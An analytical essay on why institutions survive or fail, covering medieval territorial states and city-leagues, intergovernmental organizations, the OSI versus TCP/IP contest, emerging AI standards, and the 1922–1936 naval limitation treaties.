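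The case fits the four steps well. The winners were better at standardizing rules, preventing members from shirking, and keeping promises to outsiders. Spruyt claims only that the territorial state was more efficient than the alternatives of the time, not that it was the best possible institution. He also accepts that other causes contributed, including new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and, for the Hansa, a change in where the herring went. With only three kinds of institution on one continent, nobody can measure how much each cause mattered.

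Recognition further complicates the idea of merit, because once the most powerful rulers all govern territorial states, being one is an advantage in itself, whatever it does for the people who live there. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) models the system as a cartel, in which rulers who respect one another's borders reduce competition in the "market for governance" and so keep their tax revenues high. Spruyt views the system more favourably, arguing that people in a system of many states could at least leave a bad ruler, as the Huguenots left France. The two views are compatible, because a system of states may leave people freer than a single empire would but worse off than they would be if rulers competed openly for subjects.

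### Did war select the larger states?

The sociologist Charles Tilly explained the same history differently, writing that "war made the state, and the state made war". As armies and fortifications became more expensive, larger states could better afford them. They won territory, drew more soldiers and taxes from it, and fought again, while smaller states shrank or disappeared. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 by 1918.

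Spruyt objected that military strength itself needs explaining, and that size doesn't explain it well. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60 percent higher than France's. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War had about 14,000. This comparison overstates Genoa's advantage, because it sets a wartime levy against a standing army. The Dutch Republic, a leading power of the seventeenth century, had about as many citizens as Venice.

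Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) tests the war-making account with much better data. It maps every European state between 1100 and 1790, including tiny principalities that most historians of the great powers leave out. It counts a political unit as a state if the unit has its own executive, can tax, and is not occupied by a foreign army. If war favoured large states, the typical state should have grown, and small states should have disappeared more often than large ones.

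The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. The average area rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that rise. Among states that had already lasted a century, a large one (at the 75th percentile of size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a small one (at the 25th percentile). Changes in military technology had no visible effect on this pattern.

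Abramson thinks money protected the small states. Before mass conscription, a rich town could hire soldiers and buy artillery, so small states multiplied where trade and towns were growing. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because small states might also have encouraged towns to grow. Abramson therefore used temperature changes that made land better or worse for growing cereals such as wheat. These changes affected how many townspeople an area could feed but had no obvious direct effect on its borders. By this estimate, doubling the urban population of a 100-by-100-kilometre area added roughly 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

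These findings count against Tilly more than against Spruyt. Abramson counts a league's member towns as states, but not the league itself. Lübeck, for example, enters the data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls. The data therefore don't record the Hansa's decline as the death of a state, and a town that outlived the league counts as a small state that survived. The data do conflict with Spruyt's timing. In Spruyt's account, city-leagues and city-states had declined by about 1650, whereas small states were still typical in 1790. But Spruyt's argument is about how authority works, and a small territory can be as sovereign as a large one.

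*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) defends a moderate version of Tilly's thesis. It combines Abramson's border data with records of 346 interstate wars from 1490 to 1790, and looks at how concentrated territory was rather than at the typical state. Its measure is the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state, which rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790.

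The typical state can shrink while territory becomes more concentrated. If ten states each hold a tenth of a continent, the median share is 10 percent, and two random places have a 10 percent chance of belonging to the same state. If two states instead hold 40 percent each and twenty hold 1 percent each, the median share falls to 1 percent, while the chance that two random places belong to the same state rises to 32 percent. Most people would then probably live in one of the two large states.

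Cederman and colleagues confirm that large states disappeared more often than small ones overall. But small states were more likely to disappear in wartime, and large ones in peacetime, when royal marriages and inheritance could merge whole kingdoms. States that had already gained territory through war also tended to gain more. The researchers don't claim to have isolated cause and effect, and states could also grow without war. France gained slightly more territory peacefully than by fighting in these three centuries.

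Whether war favoured larger states therefore depends partly on whether one counts states or land, and partly on the period. Concentration peaked at about 37 percent during the Second World War and had dropped to 17 percent after the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism, demands for self-determination and norms against conquest made size less of an advantage, because rulers could no longer take and keep land by force.

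### Crowding among modern organizations

International organizations compete for members, money and attention, though they don't conquer each other. According to organizational ecology, every kind of organization has a niche, meaning the social, economic and political conditions it needs. A new kind spreads quickly while its niche is fairly empty. As the niche fills up, competition for resources intensifies, so fewer organizations should be founded and more should die. Their numbers then level off and often fall.

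*Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (Abbott, Green and Keohane, 2016) uses this theory to explain why the number of intergovernmental organizations has nearly stopped growing while private regulators have multiplied. Private regulators like the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable forestry and certifies forests that meet them, barely existed in 1985. By the early 2010s, several researchers had each listed between 60 and 75 climate initiatives that were wholly or partly private, nearly all of them founded since 2000. Meanwhile, governments were founding about 20 percent fewer intergovernmental organizations than before, according to the earlier manuscript by Abbott and colleagues. Private bodies cost less to set up and can move more easily into an empty niche.

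This evidence mostly concerns foundings, so it doesn't establish that crowding kills existing organizations. Governments may have founded fewer new ones because existing organizations were already doing the work. A working paper by Abbott, Green and Keohane describes intergovernmental organizations as protecting their "turf" and expanding to fill the available space, which would keep out new organizations and protect existing ones. *Death of international organizations* offers some support for the idea that crowding kills organizations, suggesting that competition between them explains more of the deaths since the Cold War than geopolitical conflict does. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which closed while UNESCO was competing with it, may be an example.

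Competition can also change an institution without ending it. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that governments that have grown more powerful are more likely to win a larger say in an established organization when they could easily go elsewhere. If a rival body is easy to set up and works with only a few members, a dissatisfied government can credibly threaten to leave, and the organization has to adjust. If an organization is useful mainly because everyone belongs to it, the threat is weak and the old distribution of power can last for decades.

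Lipscy compares the World Bank with the International Monetary Fund, which has nearly the same members and similar voting rules. Countries can get development loans from many other lenders, whereas few bodies can replace the Fund in a financial crisis. The World Bank adjusted more readily to the rise of countries such as Japan. So an organization without serious rivals can last a long time while resisting reform. But the pressure Lipscy describes comes from members that can go elsewhere, and it makes an organization more responsive to them, not necessarily better at its task.

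### A test on 534 organizations

In *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (2024), Bernhard Reinsberg directly tested how crowding affects survival, using 534 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2014. Those that did similar work to many others were more likely to survive, which is the opposite of what ecologists would expect.

Reinsberg offered two possible reasons in advance. When similar organizations share members, governments can go forum shopping, so they have a reason to keep several running. When they share no members, their officials can still exchange information and learn from each other. For instance, the African Union Commission and the Islamic Development Bank share few member states but agreed in 2023 to work together on digitization.

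The study measures "functional overlap", or how much two organizations do the same tasks in the same fields. It distinguishes nine fields, such as trade, health and security, and eight tasks, such as funding, standard-setting and monitoring. For each pair of organizations, it calculates one cosine similarity for fields and another for tasks, then multiplies them. Each similarity is 1 if the two profiles are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If one organization works on trade and finance and another only on trade, their field similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If each has two tasks and they share one, their task similarity is 0.5, so their functional overlap is about 0.35. An organization's final score is its average overlap with all the others.

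Reinsberg then used probit models, which estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case survival, changes with several factors. One set of models uses each organization's overlap in every year, recalculated as other organizations come and go. Another uses only the organization's overlap when it was founded. The models also account for region, period and field, and some account for the number of members and whether the organization has an independent secretariat. In both sets, organizations with more overlap are more likely to survive, although the statistical evidence weakens somewhat as Reinsberg adds more of these factors.

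The table gives the estimated probability of survival for organizations with the lowest and the highest overlap at founding. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Overlap with | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier organizations | 57.5% (41.4–73.5) | 89.7% (80.8–98.6) |
| Earlier organizations with at least one member in common | 58.4% (39.7–77.1) | 90.6% (80.5–99.9) |
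| Earlier organizations with no member in common | No clear relationship | No clear relationship |

A rise from 57.5 to 89.7 percent is large, but it compares the two extremes of the sample. Most organizations lie between them, so the usual difference is smaller. In a separate model of how long organizations lasted before they ended, the gap between the extremes is about 19 years. That figure is less reliable, because the model needs strong assumptions to separate the chance that an organization ends from the timing of its end.

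Reinsberg favours the forum-shopping explanation because overlap matters only between organizations with common members. The study then divides organizations into two halves by how many of nine powerful states (the G7 countries, China and Russia) they share with the organizations around them. These states have the most to gain from choosing between forums, and enough diplomats to do it. Overlap is associated with survival in the half where powerful states are prominent, but not in the other half. This fits the explanation, although a direct test of the difference between the halves would be stronger evidence. Powerful members do not protect organizations in general. In one of the additional models, organizations with more powerful members were less likely to survive.

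Reinsberg says that the tests are not causal. Governments may found many similar bodies in fields where they badly want to cooperate, and the same demand may keep those bodies alive. The models compare organizations within the same field, which removes part of this problem, but the nine fields are broad. Common members could also help in ways unrelated to forum shopping, such as by passing information and money from one organization to another. The study has no direct measure of how often governments switch forums.

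In these data, international organizations whose work overlapped heavily with that of others died less often, which is evidence against the view that such overlap is usually dangerous for them.

### When several forums suit the same members

The medieval and modern cases differ in what members had to give up to join another institution. A town that placed itself under a prince left the Hansa, so the prince gained a town and the Hansa lost one. A government that joins a new international organization can usually stay in the old one, and often has reasons to. Members must agree to close an organization formally, and a few governments that still find it useful can refuse.

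Case studies suggest what governments gain from having several forums. In West Africa, the African Union and the Economic Community of West African States already dealt with security, but governments added a Multinational Joint Task Force to fight the armed group Boko Haram. Henneberg and Plank, cited by Reinsberg, attribute this to Nigeria's regional ambitions and its resistance to outside intervention, rather than to any finding that the new force would work better. In trade, Christina Davis found that overlapping agreements let governments choose the rules that favour the outcome they want.

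Scholars disagree about whether overlap between institutions harms cooperation. Daniel Drezner argues that overlapping bodies produce conflicting rules and wasteful duplication. Benjamin Faude argues that smaller trade agreements have helped the World Trade Organization and its predecessor to expand, because governments with different preferences could settle some of their disputes elsewhere. Both could be right, for different fields or different members. In both accounts, an organization can survive without outperforming its rivals.

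The effect on the quality of the survivors is harder to establish. Reinsberg used Gray's data to check whether overlap just keeps zombie organizations going. Only 43 regional economic organizations had the necessary data, and 35 of them (81 percent) had been zombies in at least one year. Gray's own share is much lower, partly because this test counts an organization that was a zombie even once. More overlap went with a higher chance of being a zombie where powerful states were less prominent, and with a lower chance where they were more prominent. Only eight organizations were never zombies, and they were divided between two groups, so coding a few organizations differently could change the result. If it holds, powerful governments maintain several bodies and use them, while weaker ones keep duplicates that they can't afford to run properly.

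This makes the survival of rival institutions poor evidence of their merit. It shows that members with enough influence still want them, perhaps for the work they do, the votes and allies they offer, or as insurance. A new body, such as the AI cooperation organization the Chinese government has promoted, could therefore last for decades beside older ones without replacing them or doing better.

An idle institution can be worth keeping. Felix Biermann describes an "institutional reserve" in European defence. European Union members left PESCO, the Union's framework for closer military cooperation, dormant while they preferred to work through smaller groups. They revived it when Brexit increased the need for common defence.

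## Why do some technical standards outlast their rivals?

A government can belong to several international organizations at once, but people usually need the technical standard that everyone around them uses, so a standard that falls behind can lose nearly all its users. A fire hose, for instance, fits only one kind of hydrant. When fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in the early 1900s, crews came from as far away as New York and mostly had to stand by because their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. Rival standards coexist more easily where their users seldom deal with each other. For example, the difference between American letter paper and A4 bothered almost nobody until people began sending each other files.

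### How a standards body works

Two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write about 80 percent of international product standards, according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). Each country has one member, which in most rich countries is a private institute. At the start of 2010, ISO had 105 members and the IEC had 57. Working groups draft the standards, and ISO alone has more than 2,400 of them. Most of ISO's roughly 50,000 participants come from industry, and their companies pay for their time and travel. Consumer groups and other non-commercial interests may take part, but fewer of them can afford to.

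A standard passes through five stages:

1. Proposal: members agree to start the work and decide what it should cover.
2. Preparation: a working group of experts writes a draft.
3. Committee: the wider technical committee revises the draft until it reaches consensus.
4. Enquiry: every national member can comment on the result.
5. Approval: the members vote on the final text, with one vote per country, and adoption takes a supermajority.

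Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition, and an objection counts only if it has a technical reason. Members can't return to a question settled at an earlier stage unless they reject the whole draft. A company that joins at the beginning therefore has far more influence than one that first comments at the enquiry stage.

Governments can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into law, and large buyers can require it in their contracts. World Trade Organization rules require member states to base technical laws that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. A company may then have to follow the standard to sell its product.

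Some standards never go through a committee. Microsoft Windows became one because so many people bought it.

### OSI against TCP/IP

In the 1970s IBM, Honeywell and other computer makers each had their own protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, so their networks could not communicate with one another. Engineers agreed they needed a common set but disagreed about its design. IBM and the European telephone monopolies wanted "virtual circuits", which set up a connection before any data moves, as a telephone call does. Many computer scientists preferred "datagrams", small packets that travel separately, like letters.

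Historian Andrew Russell's *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) traces the rivalry between the Internet protocols, known as TCP/IP, and Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to 1975. That year the CCITT, the telephone engineers' standards committee, rejected a datagram protocol submitted by an international group of researchers as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, the group's chairman, resigned and went to work for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of ARPA contractors. Many of the researchers Cerf had left behind turned to ISO, which set up a committee in 1977 to write OSI as a complete set of networking standards.

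| Year | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | Cerf and Kahn publish their design |
| 1978 | Delegates from ten countries hold the first full meeting | |
| 1983 | | ARPA's network switches to TCP/IP on 1 January |
| 1984 | ISO publishes the OSI reference model, the overall plan | |
| 1985 | The US National Research Council advises the Defense Department to move to OSI | The US National Science Foundation requires TCP/IP on the university networks it funds |
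| 1988 | The US government announces that its agencies must buy OSI | |
| 1990 | The US requirement takes effect | The Internet connects about 3,000 networks |
| 1994–95 | European governments and then the United States drop their OSI policies | The Internet has millions of computers |

By the mid-1980s OSI looked certain to win. Its supporters included the European Economic Community, national governments on three continents, IBM, and General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of incompatible machines.

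The US requirement to specify OSI was weak, because an agency could meet it and keep using TCP/IP. The *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, sets out the terms. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify OSI when they bought networking products that did the same job as OSI protocols. But they could also buy other protocols "for the indefinite future", and the head of an agency could waive the rule.

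In 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. It told agencies to consider technical quality and the market as well as a protocol's official status, and NIST proposed to stop requiring agencies to use one particular set. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* ended that requirement and let agencies choose Internet standards instead.

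### Why OSI lost

OSI's committees were slow, and their compromises made the standards complicated. ISO let any interested party take part, including companies that stood to lose from a common standard. One American delegate recalled that IBM's representatives played the quarrelling delegations "like a violin". When the computer scientists and the telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, they put both into OSI. The transport layer, which manages the delivery of data between two computers, ended up with five versions. A trade journalist reported in 1987 that a full test of one transport protocol would take 100 million scenarios.

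TCP/IP's designers had fewer people to satisfy, and they tested the protocols on a running network. ARPA also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems such as Unix, so many universities received it with their computers. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) credits the constant testing of prototypes for the Internet's victory. That account comes from the winning side, but OSI's own supporters had similar complaints about OSI. At a European meeting in 1989, one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

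Price mattered too. Anyone could download the TCP/IP specifications for free, whereas ISO sold paper copies of its documents. Networking companies also had customers who wanted equipment straight away. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) argues that histories centred on government and universities neglect start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com, which grew by selling equipment to large organizations that were already connecting their networks.

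Each new user then made TCP/IP more useful to the next. Economists call this a network effect, and they call the people and equipment already committed to a standard its installed base. The Internet engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) called Russell's article largely accurate in a reply, but thought it put too much weight on committee procedure and too little on TCP/IP's head start in users.

TCP/IP had a smaller head start in business than in universities. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards* (2003), cite figures that put TCP/IP products at 15 percent of the traffic on multinational companies' networks in 1989 and an estimated 18 percent in 1991, while OSI products went from 2 to 4 percent. Most of the traffic ran on neither, so OSI still had a large market to win when the American mandate took effect, but it had few finished products to offer.

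The operators of a European Unix network reported that researchers wanted a graphics program that worked and didn't ask whether it used OSI. SURFnet, the Dutch university network, added a TCP/IP backbone in 1992 despite the official preference for OSI. It also published a pamphlet with measurements showing that TCP/IP ran nearly five times faster on its own than on top of X.25, the older telephone-company standard that OSI had absorbed.

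### Could OSI have won?

If a small early lead can decide a contest, the worse standard may win. Users may then stay with it because switching would take too much money or effort, a situation called lock-in. The economist Paul David's well-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this example and argue that markets rarely keep an inferior product when buyers know a better one is available.

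Maathuis and Smit tested the TCP/IP case by collecting what experts wrote in trade magazines and reports while buyers were still choosing between TCP/IP and OSI. The experts preferred OSI for some tasks, such as file transfer, and worried about TCP/IP's poor security and shrinking supply of addresses. But on balance they favoured TCP/IP, which was cheaper, faster and available. Maathuis and Smit conclude that buyers did not knowingly settle for the worse standard.

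That conclusion is fairly narrow. Some reviewers counted TCP/IP's availability and popularity in its favour, so their verdicts partly reflect the installed base that the test was meant to exclude. The test also compares the products that existed, not those that might have existed if OSI's committees had finished five years earlier. NIST wrote in 1994 that the outcome might have been quite different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before the Internet became entrenched.

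If the CCITT had accepted the 1975 proposal, Cerf might have stayed and the two camps might never have formed. American public money supported TCP/IP for two decades, and its sponsors used compulsion more effectively than OSI's did. When ARPA stopped supporting its old protocol on 1 January 1983, contractors had to switch or lose their normal connection. The later OSI mandate carried no penalty as immediate. The case is therefore not an example of a free market defeating government planning.

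The Internet nearly adopted parts of OSI. In 1992, as addresses ran short, several Internet leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol as a replacement for IP, the part of TCP/IP that handles addressing. Russell describes hundreds of engineers howling in protest and throwing out their leaders for heresy. Dave Crocker (2013), then a member of the Internet's engineering steering group, calls this a gross mischaracterization. In Crocker's account, the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and the engineers rebelled because the leaders had picked it before the community finished comparing the candidates.

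The engineers wrote their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996. Seventeen years later it carried about 1 percent of Internet traffic, although people knew that the old version was running out of addresses. ARPA had switched a small network to a new protocol by setting a date, but nobody could do that for the whole Internet. The Internet adopted some of OSI's better ideas, including a directory system for looking up users. Banks kept using X.25 for electronic payments long after the larger contest was over.

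### Who wins inside a standards body

Most standards never face an outside rival like TCP/IP. Instead, participants compete inside ISO or the IEC over whose technical preferences go into the text. Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence there depends mainly on how well its own standards system fits the international one. Other theories are that powerful countries get their way, or that standard-setting is a science in which experts look for the best solution and nobody systematically loses.

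European countries usually have a single national standards body, organized much like ISO. This body learns of new proposals early, tells companies about them and settles on one national position. The United States has several hundred standards organizations, which compete with each other, earn part of their income by selling their own standards, and offer news from ISO as a benefit to paying members. American companies therefore tend to join ISO discussions late and disagree with each other in public.

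To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts in 2001 and 2002. The survey covered five industries (chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel) in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of about 32 percent, which is roughly double the usual rate for a business survey.

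| Statement | US firms agreeing | European firms agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Standards will increasingly be developed at the international level | 87% | 95% |
| Standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level | 52% | 93% |

American firms also reported more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practices. Firms on both sides rated early involvement as by far the most important reason for success, and more frequent participants did get their way more often.

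These are managers' own impressions, and managers who care about standards were probably more likely to reply. A second comparison strengthens the argument. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), which summarizes their wider study of more than 2,000 firms, Büthe and Mattli report that the pattern reverses in accounting, where the United States has the more unified system and American interests tend to prevail. National power can't easily explain why the same country wins in one field and loses in the other.

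Americans have often given a simpler explanation for their losses. The American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS, 2011) records their complaint that European countries vote as a block at ISO and the IEC, where Germany and the United States have one vote each. Block voting may well help the Europeans, but it can't fully explain the American losses if the first drafts already suit the Europeans, since the formal votes come near the end.

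The survey also helps explain how a standard can survive a good deal of resentment when companies would lose more by leaving than by staying. Nearly half of the American respondents disliked the move to international standards, but their companies could not easily stay out because growing markets such as India and Brazil were writing those standards into their regulations.

### When a standard enforces itself

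Compatibility standards mostly solve coordination problems, so they need few inspectors once everyone has adopted them. A manufacturer gains no advantage over its competitors by making a shipping container ten centimetres too wide, because the container won't fit the ship. The difficult part is agreeing on a standard. Countries still use different electrical plugs because many of them would have to replace every socket to adopt a common design.

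Safety standards are different, because meeting them costs money and customers often can't tell which companies have done so. Suppose customers buy only from companies that claim to meet a standard, their business is worth 10 to a company, and meeting the standard costs 4. An honest company gains 10 − 4 = 6. A company that cheats avoids that cost but loses all its customers if caught, so if the chance of being caught is p, it gains 10 × (1 − p) on average. Cheating is therefore more profitable unless p is at least 0.4. If meeting the standard costs 8 instead, p has to be at least 0.8.

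Violations of a network protocol are almost always detected, because a computer that breaks the rules fails to connect. For a gas stove that might leak after years of use, the chance of detection may be very low without independent testing. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The test procedure was a good common standard, but Volkswagen used it to sell cars that exceeded the emissions limits on the road.

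A single safety standard can involve both coordination and collaboration problems. For example, a standard might set out how to test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Agreeing on the test and the reporting format is mainly a coordination problem, because developers, customers and regulators all benefit from being able to compare models. If the standard also tells developers to withhold any model that fails, it creates a collaboration problem, because a company that releases one anyway may take customers from those that wait. That requirement needs someone who can check the results and impose a penalty. The reporting format could stay in use for decades after companies stopped withholding models that fail.

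### AI standards in late 2026

Convergence is clearest on management procedures. The United States and China both take part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and sets out how organizations should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. Outside auditors can certify that an organization follows it. China adopted it as a voluntary national standard in 2024. But rivals can agree to it without giving up much, because it places no limit on how capable an AI model may be.

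Software developers have also converged on a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Much like TCP/IP in its early years, the protocol was free and came with working code. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, even though a competitor had written it.

The US government has mostly left the choice of technical standards to industry. NIST says it no longer needs to mandate standards that duplicate industry's own, and a 1995 law directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is also voluntary.

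China has gone further in making standards compulsory. Since September 2025, a national standard has specified how companies must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Adobe, Microsoft and other Western companies support a different format for recording where content came from. The rivalry is fairly mild because a file can carry both kinds of label, so neither standard has to replace the other the way TCP/IP replaced most of OSI.

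The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for risky uses of AI, and in 2023 the European Commission asked two regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical detail. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised" standards will get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the requirements those standards cover. The standards will be voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them will have to prove its compliance some other way.

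The two bodies were supposed to finish by August 2025, but that April Euronews (2025) reported that they would need until 2026 and that the Commission might offer temporary guidance. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, a very large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international work did not cover. Those requirements are also why Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

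In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. Smaller groups work faster, as ARPA's contractors did, but they give outsiders less say. Someone who later complained to the European Ombudsman had already questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and range of experts.

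The standards won't take legal effect as soon as they are published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each one against the Act and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. OSI never had legal backing this strong, so a late European standard could still succeed where OSI failed. It could also spread abroad if companies find it cheaper to build one product for every market. Büthe and Mattli note that one government's rules can become the global standard this way. Companies would then have good reason to claim they follow the standard, and European regulators would still have to find out whether they do.

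## Why did the naval limits of 1922 to 1936 fail?

A limit on battleships is harder to keep than a network protocol, because each navy gains if it keeps building while the others stop. The five largest naval powers still agreed to one in Washington on 6 February 1922. The limit expired at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew, and five years later Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

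### What the five powers agreed

The Washington Naval Treaty mainly covered capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that governments then treated as the measure of naval power. It set a maximum tonnage for each country, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
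|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also created a "building holiday", which barred the parties from starting new capital ships until November 1931, with a few agreed exceptions such as two British ships. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. Each government had to report the dates and dimensions of its new ships, but the others had no right to inspect them. Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, but no earlier than 31 December 1936.

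Two further agreements dealt with Asia. In the first, four powers promised to consult each other in a crisis. This promise replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans. In the second, nine governments promised to respect China's territory and to trade there on equal terms.

Saving money was a main reason to sign. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) puts naval spending for fiscal 1922 at 32 percent of the national budget in Japan, 12 percent in the United States and 9 percent in Britain. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022) quotes him as saying there was no chance of building it and that he wanted an opportunity to scrap the plan.

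Japan's admirals wanted 70 percent of American strength, not 60. They expected any war to be decided by one great battle in the Pacific and doubted they could win it with less. But they told Katō that if the conference broke up, Japan could not match the United States in an unrestricted building race. The freeze on bases partly made up for the lower ratio, since an American fleet would have fewer places to resupply on its way across the ocean.

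### Competition moves to cruisers

Cruisers are smaller warships that scout for a fleet and guard or attack merchant ships. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build. This was because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, so Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to hunt them.

The treaty's maximum size for cruisers soon became the standard size. Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones had usually carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 the three largest navies all wanted 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, and Japan and Britain began building them. The treaty wasn't the only cause, because an American admiral had already proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons in 1920. But it made large cruisers more valuable, since they were now the most powerful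 surface warships a navy could build in any number.

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships, but only Britain and Japan took part. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to protect trade routes around the world. According to Szudarek, it planned to divide cruisers into heavy and light classes. The American navy had few Pacific bases and wanted fewer, larger ships with a long range. An equal tonnage limit couldn't settle the dispute, because 300,000 tons would allow 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 40 of 7,500 tons, and the two sides disagreed about which fleet was stronger. The conference broke up after six weeks. Congress later passed its largest naval construction bill in a decade.

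In London in 1930, the powers extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936, and the United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Roger Dingman's 2010 overview for the U.S. Naval Institute describes the compromise that made this possible. Japan got 69.75 percent of American strength in these smaller ships overall, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have 72 percent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935.

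In December 1934 the Japanese government gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a second London conference, which opened a year later, its delegates demanded the same upper limit for the Japanese, American and British navies. The Americans and British refused, and the Japanese walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain and the United States then signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but no longer the total size of each fleet.

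### Why did Japan leave in 1934?

Many Japanese officers resented the unequal ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. But the navy minister thought the ratio was an advantage, because it held back a much richer rival. Japan kept to the capital-ship limit for more than a decade, and the 1930 treaty gave it almost the 70 percent in smaller ships that its navy had asked for. Resentment therefore explains what Japan demanded in 1935 better than it explains why Japan left when it did.

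Changes in Japanese politics fit the dates more closely. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy of limitation among officers, especially those on the Naval General Staff. The navy minister had kept these opponents in check until he died in 1923. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. Six weeks later an attacker shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. *Return to great power competition* recounts that from mid-1933 the navy also argued its case directly to the public.

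The governments that signed the treaties were therefore relying on a few Japanese leaders who could lose control of policy. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, Ernest May reports that political scientists drew a similar warning from the case during the Cold War, arguing that arms agreements need lasting public support and that negotiators shouldn't assume public opinion will restrain the other side. He cites Kaufman (1990), *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, as a leading example. Fanning's comparison supports the second point, because Japanese peace groups were small, faced censorship and had far less access to policymakers than American ones.

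Events in Asia helped the treaty's opponents. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, fighting broke out in Shanghai in January 1932, and Japan announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in March 1933. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that also tries to settle political conflicts from arms control that only sets technical limits. The Washington agreements were of the first kind, so the conquest of Manchuria undermined the promises about China that accompanied the naval limits. When a general disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, the Japanese government refused to discuss political questions there.

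Still, a quarrel over Asia can't explain every setback. The Geneva conference failed in a fairly calm period, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed. The London conference succeeded three years later without a new settlement in Asia. Governments could reach a technical deal when none of them expected war soon, but the deal couldn't survive once the Japanese government chose expansion.

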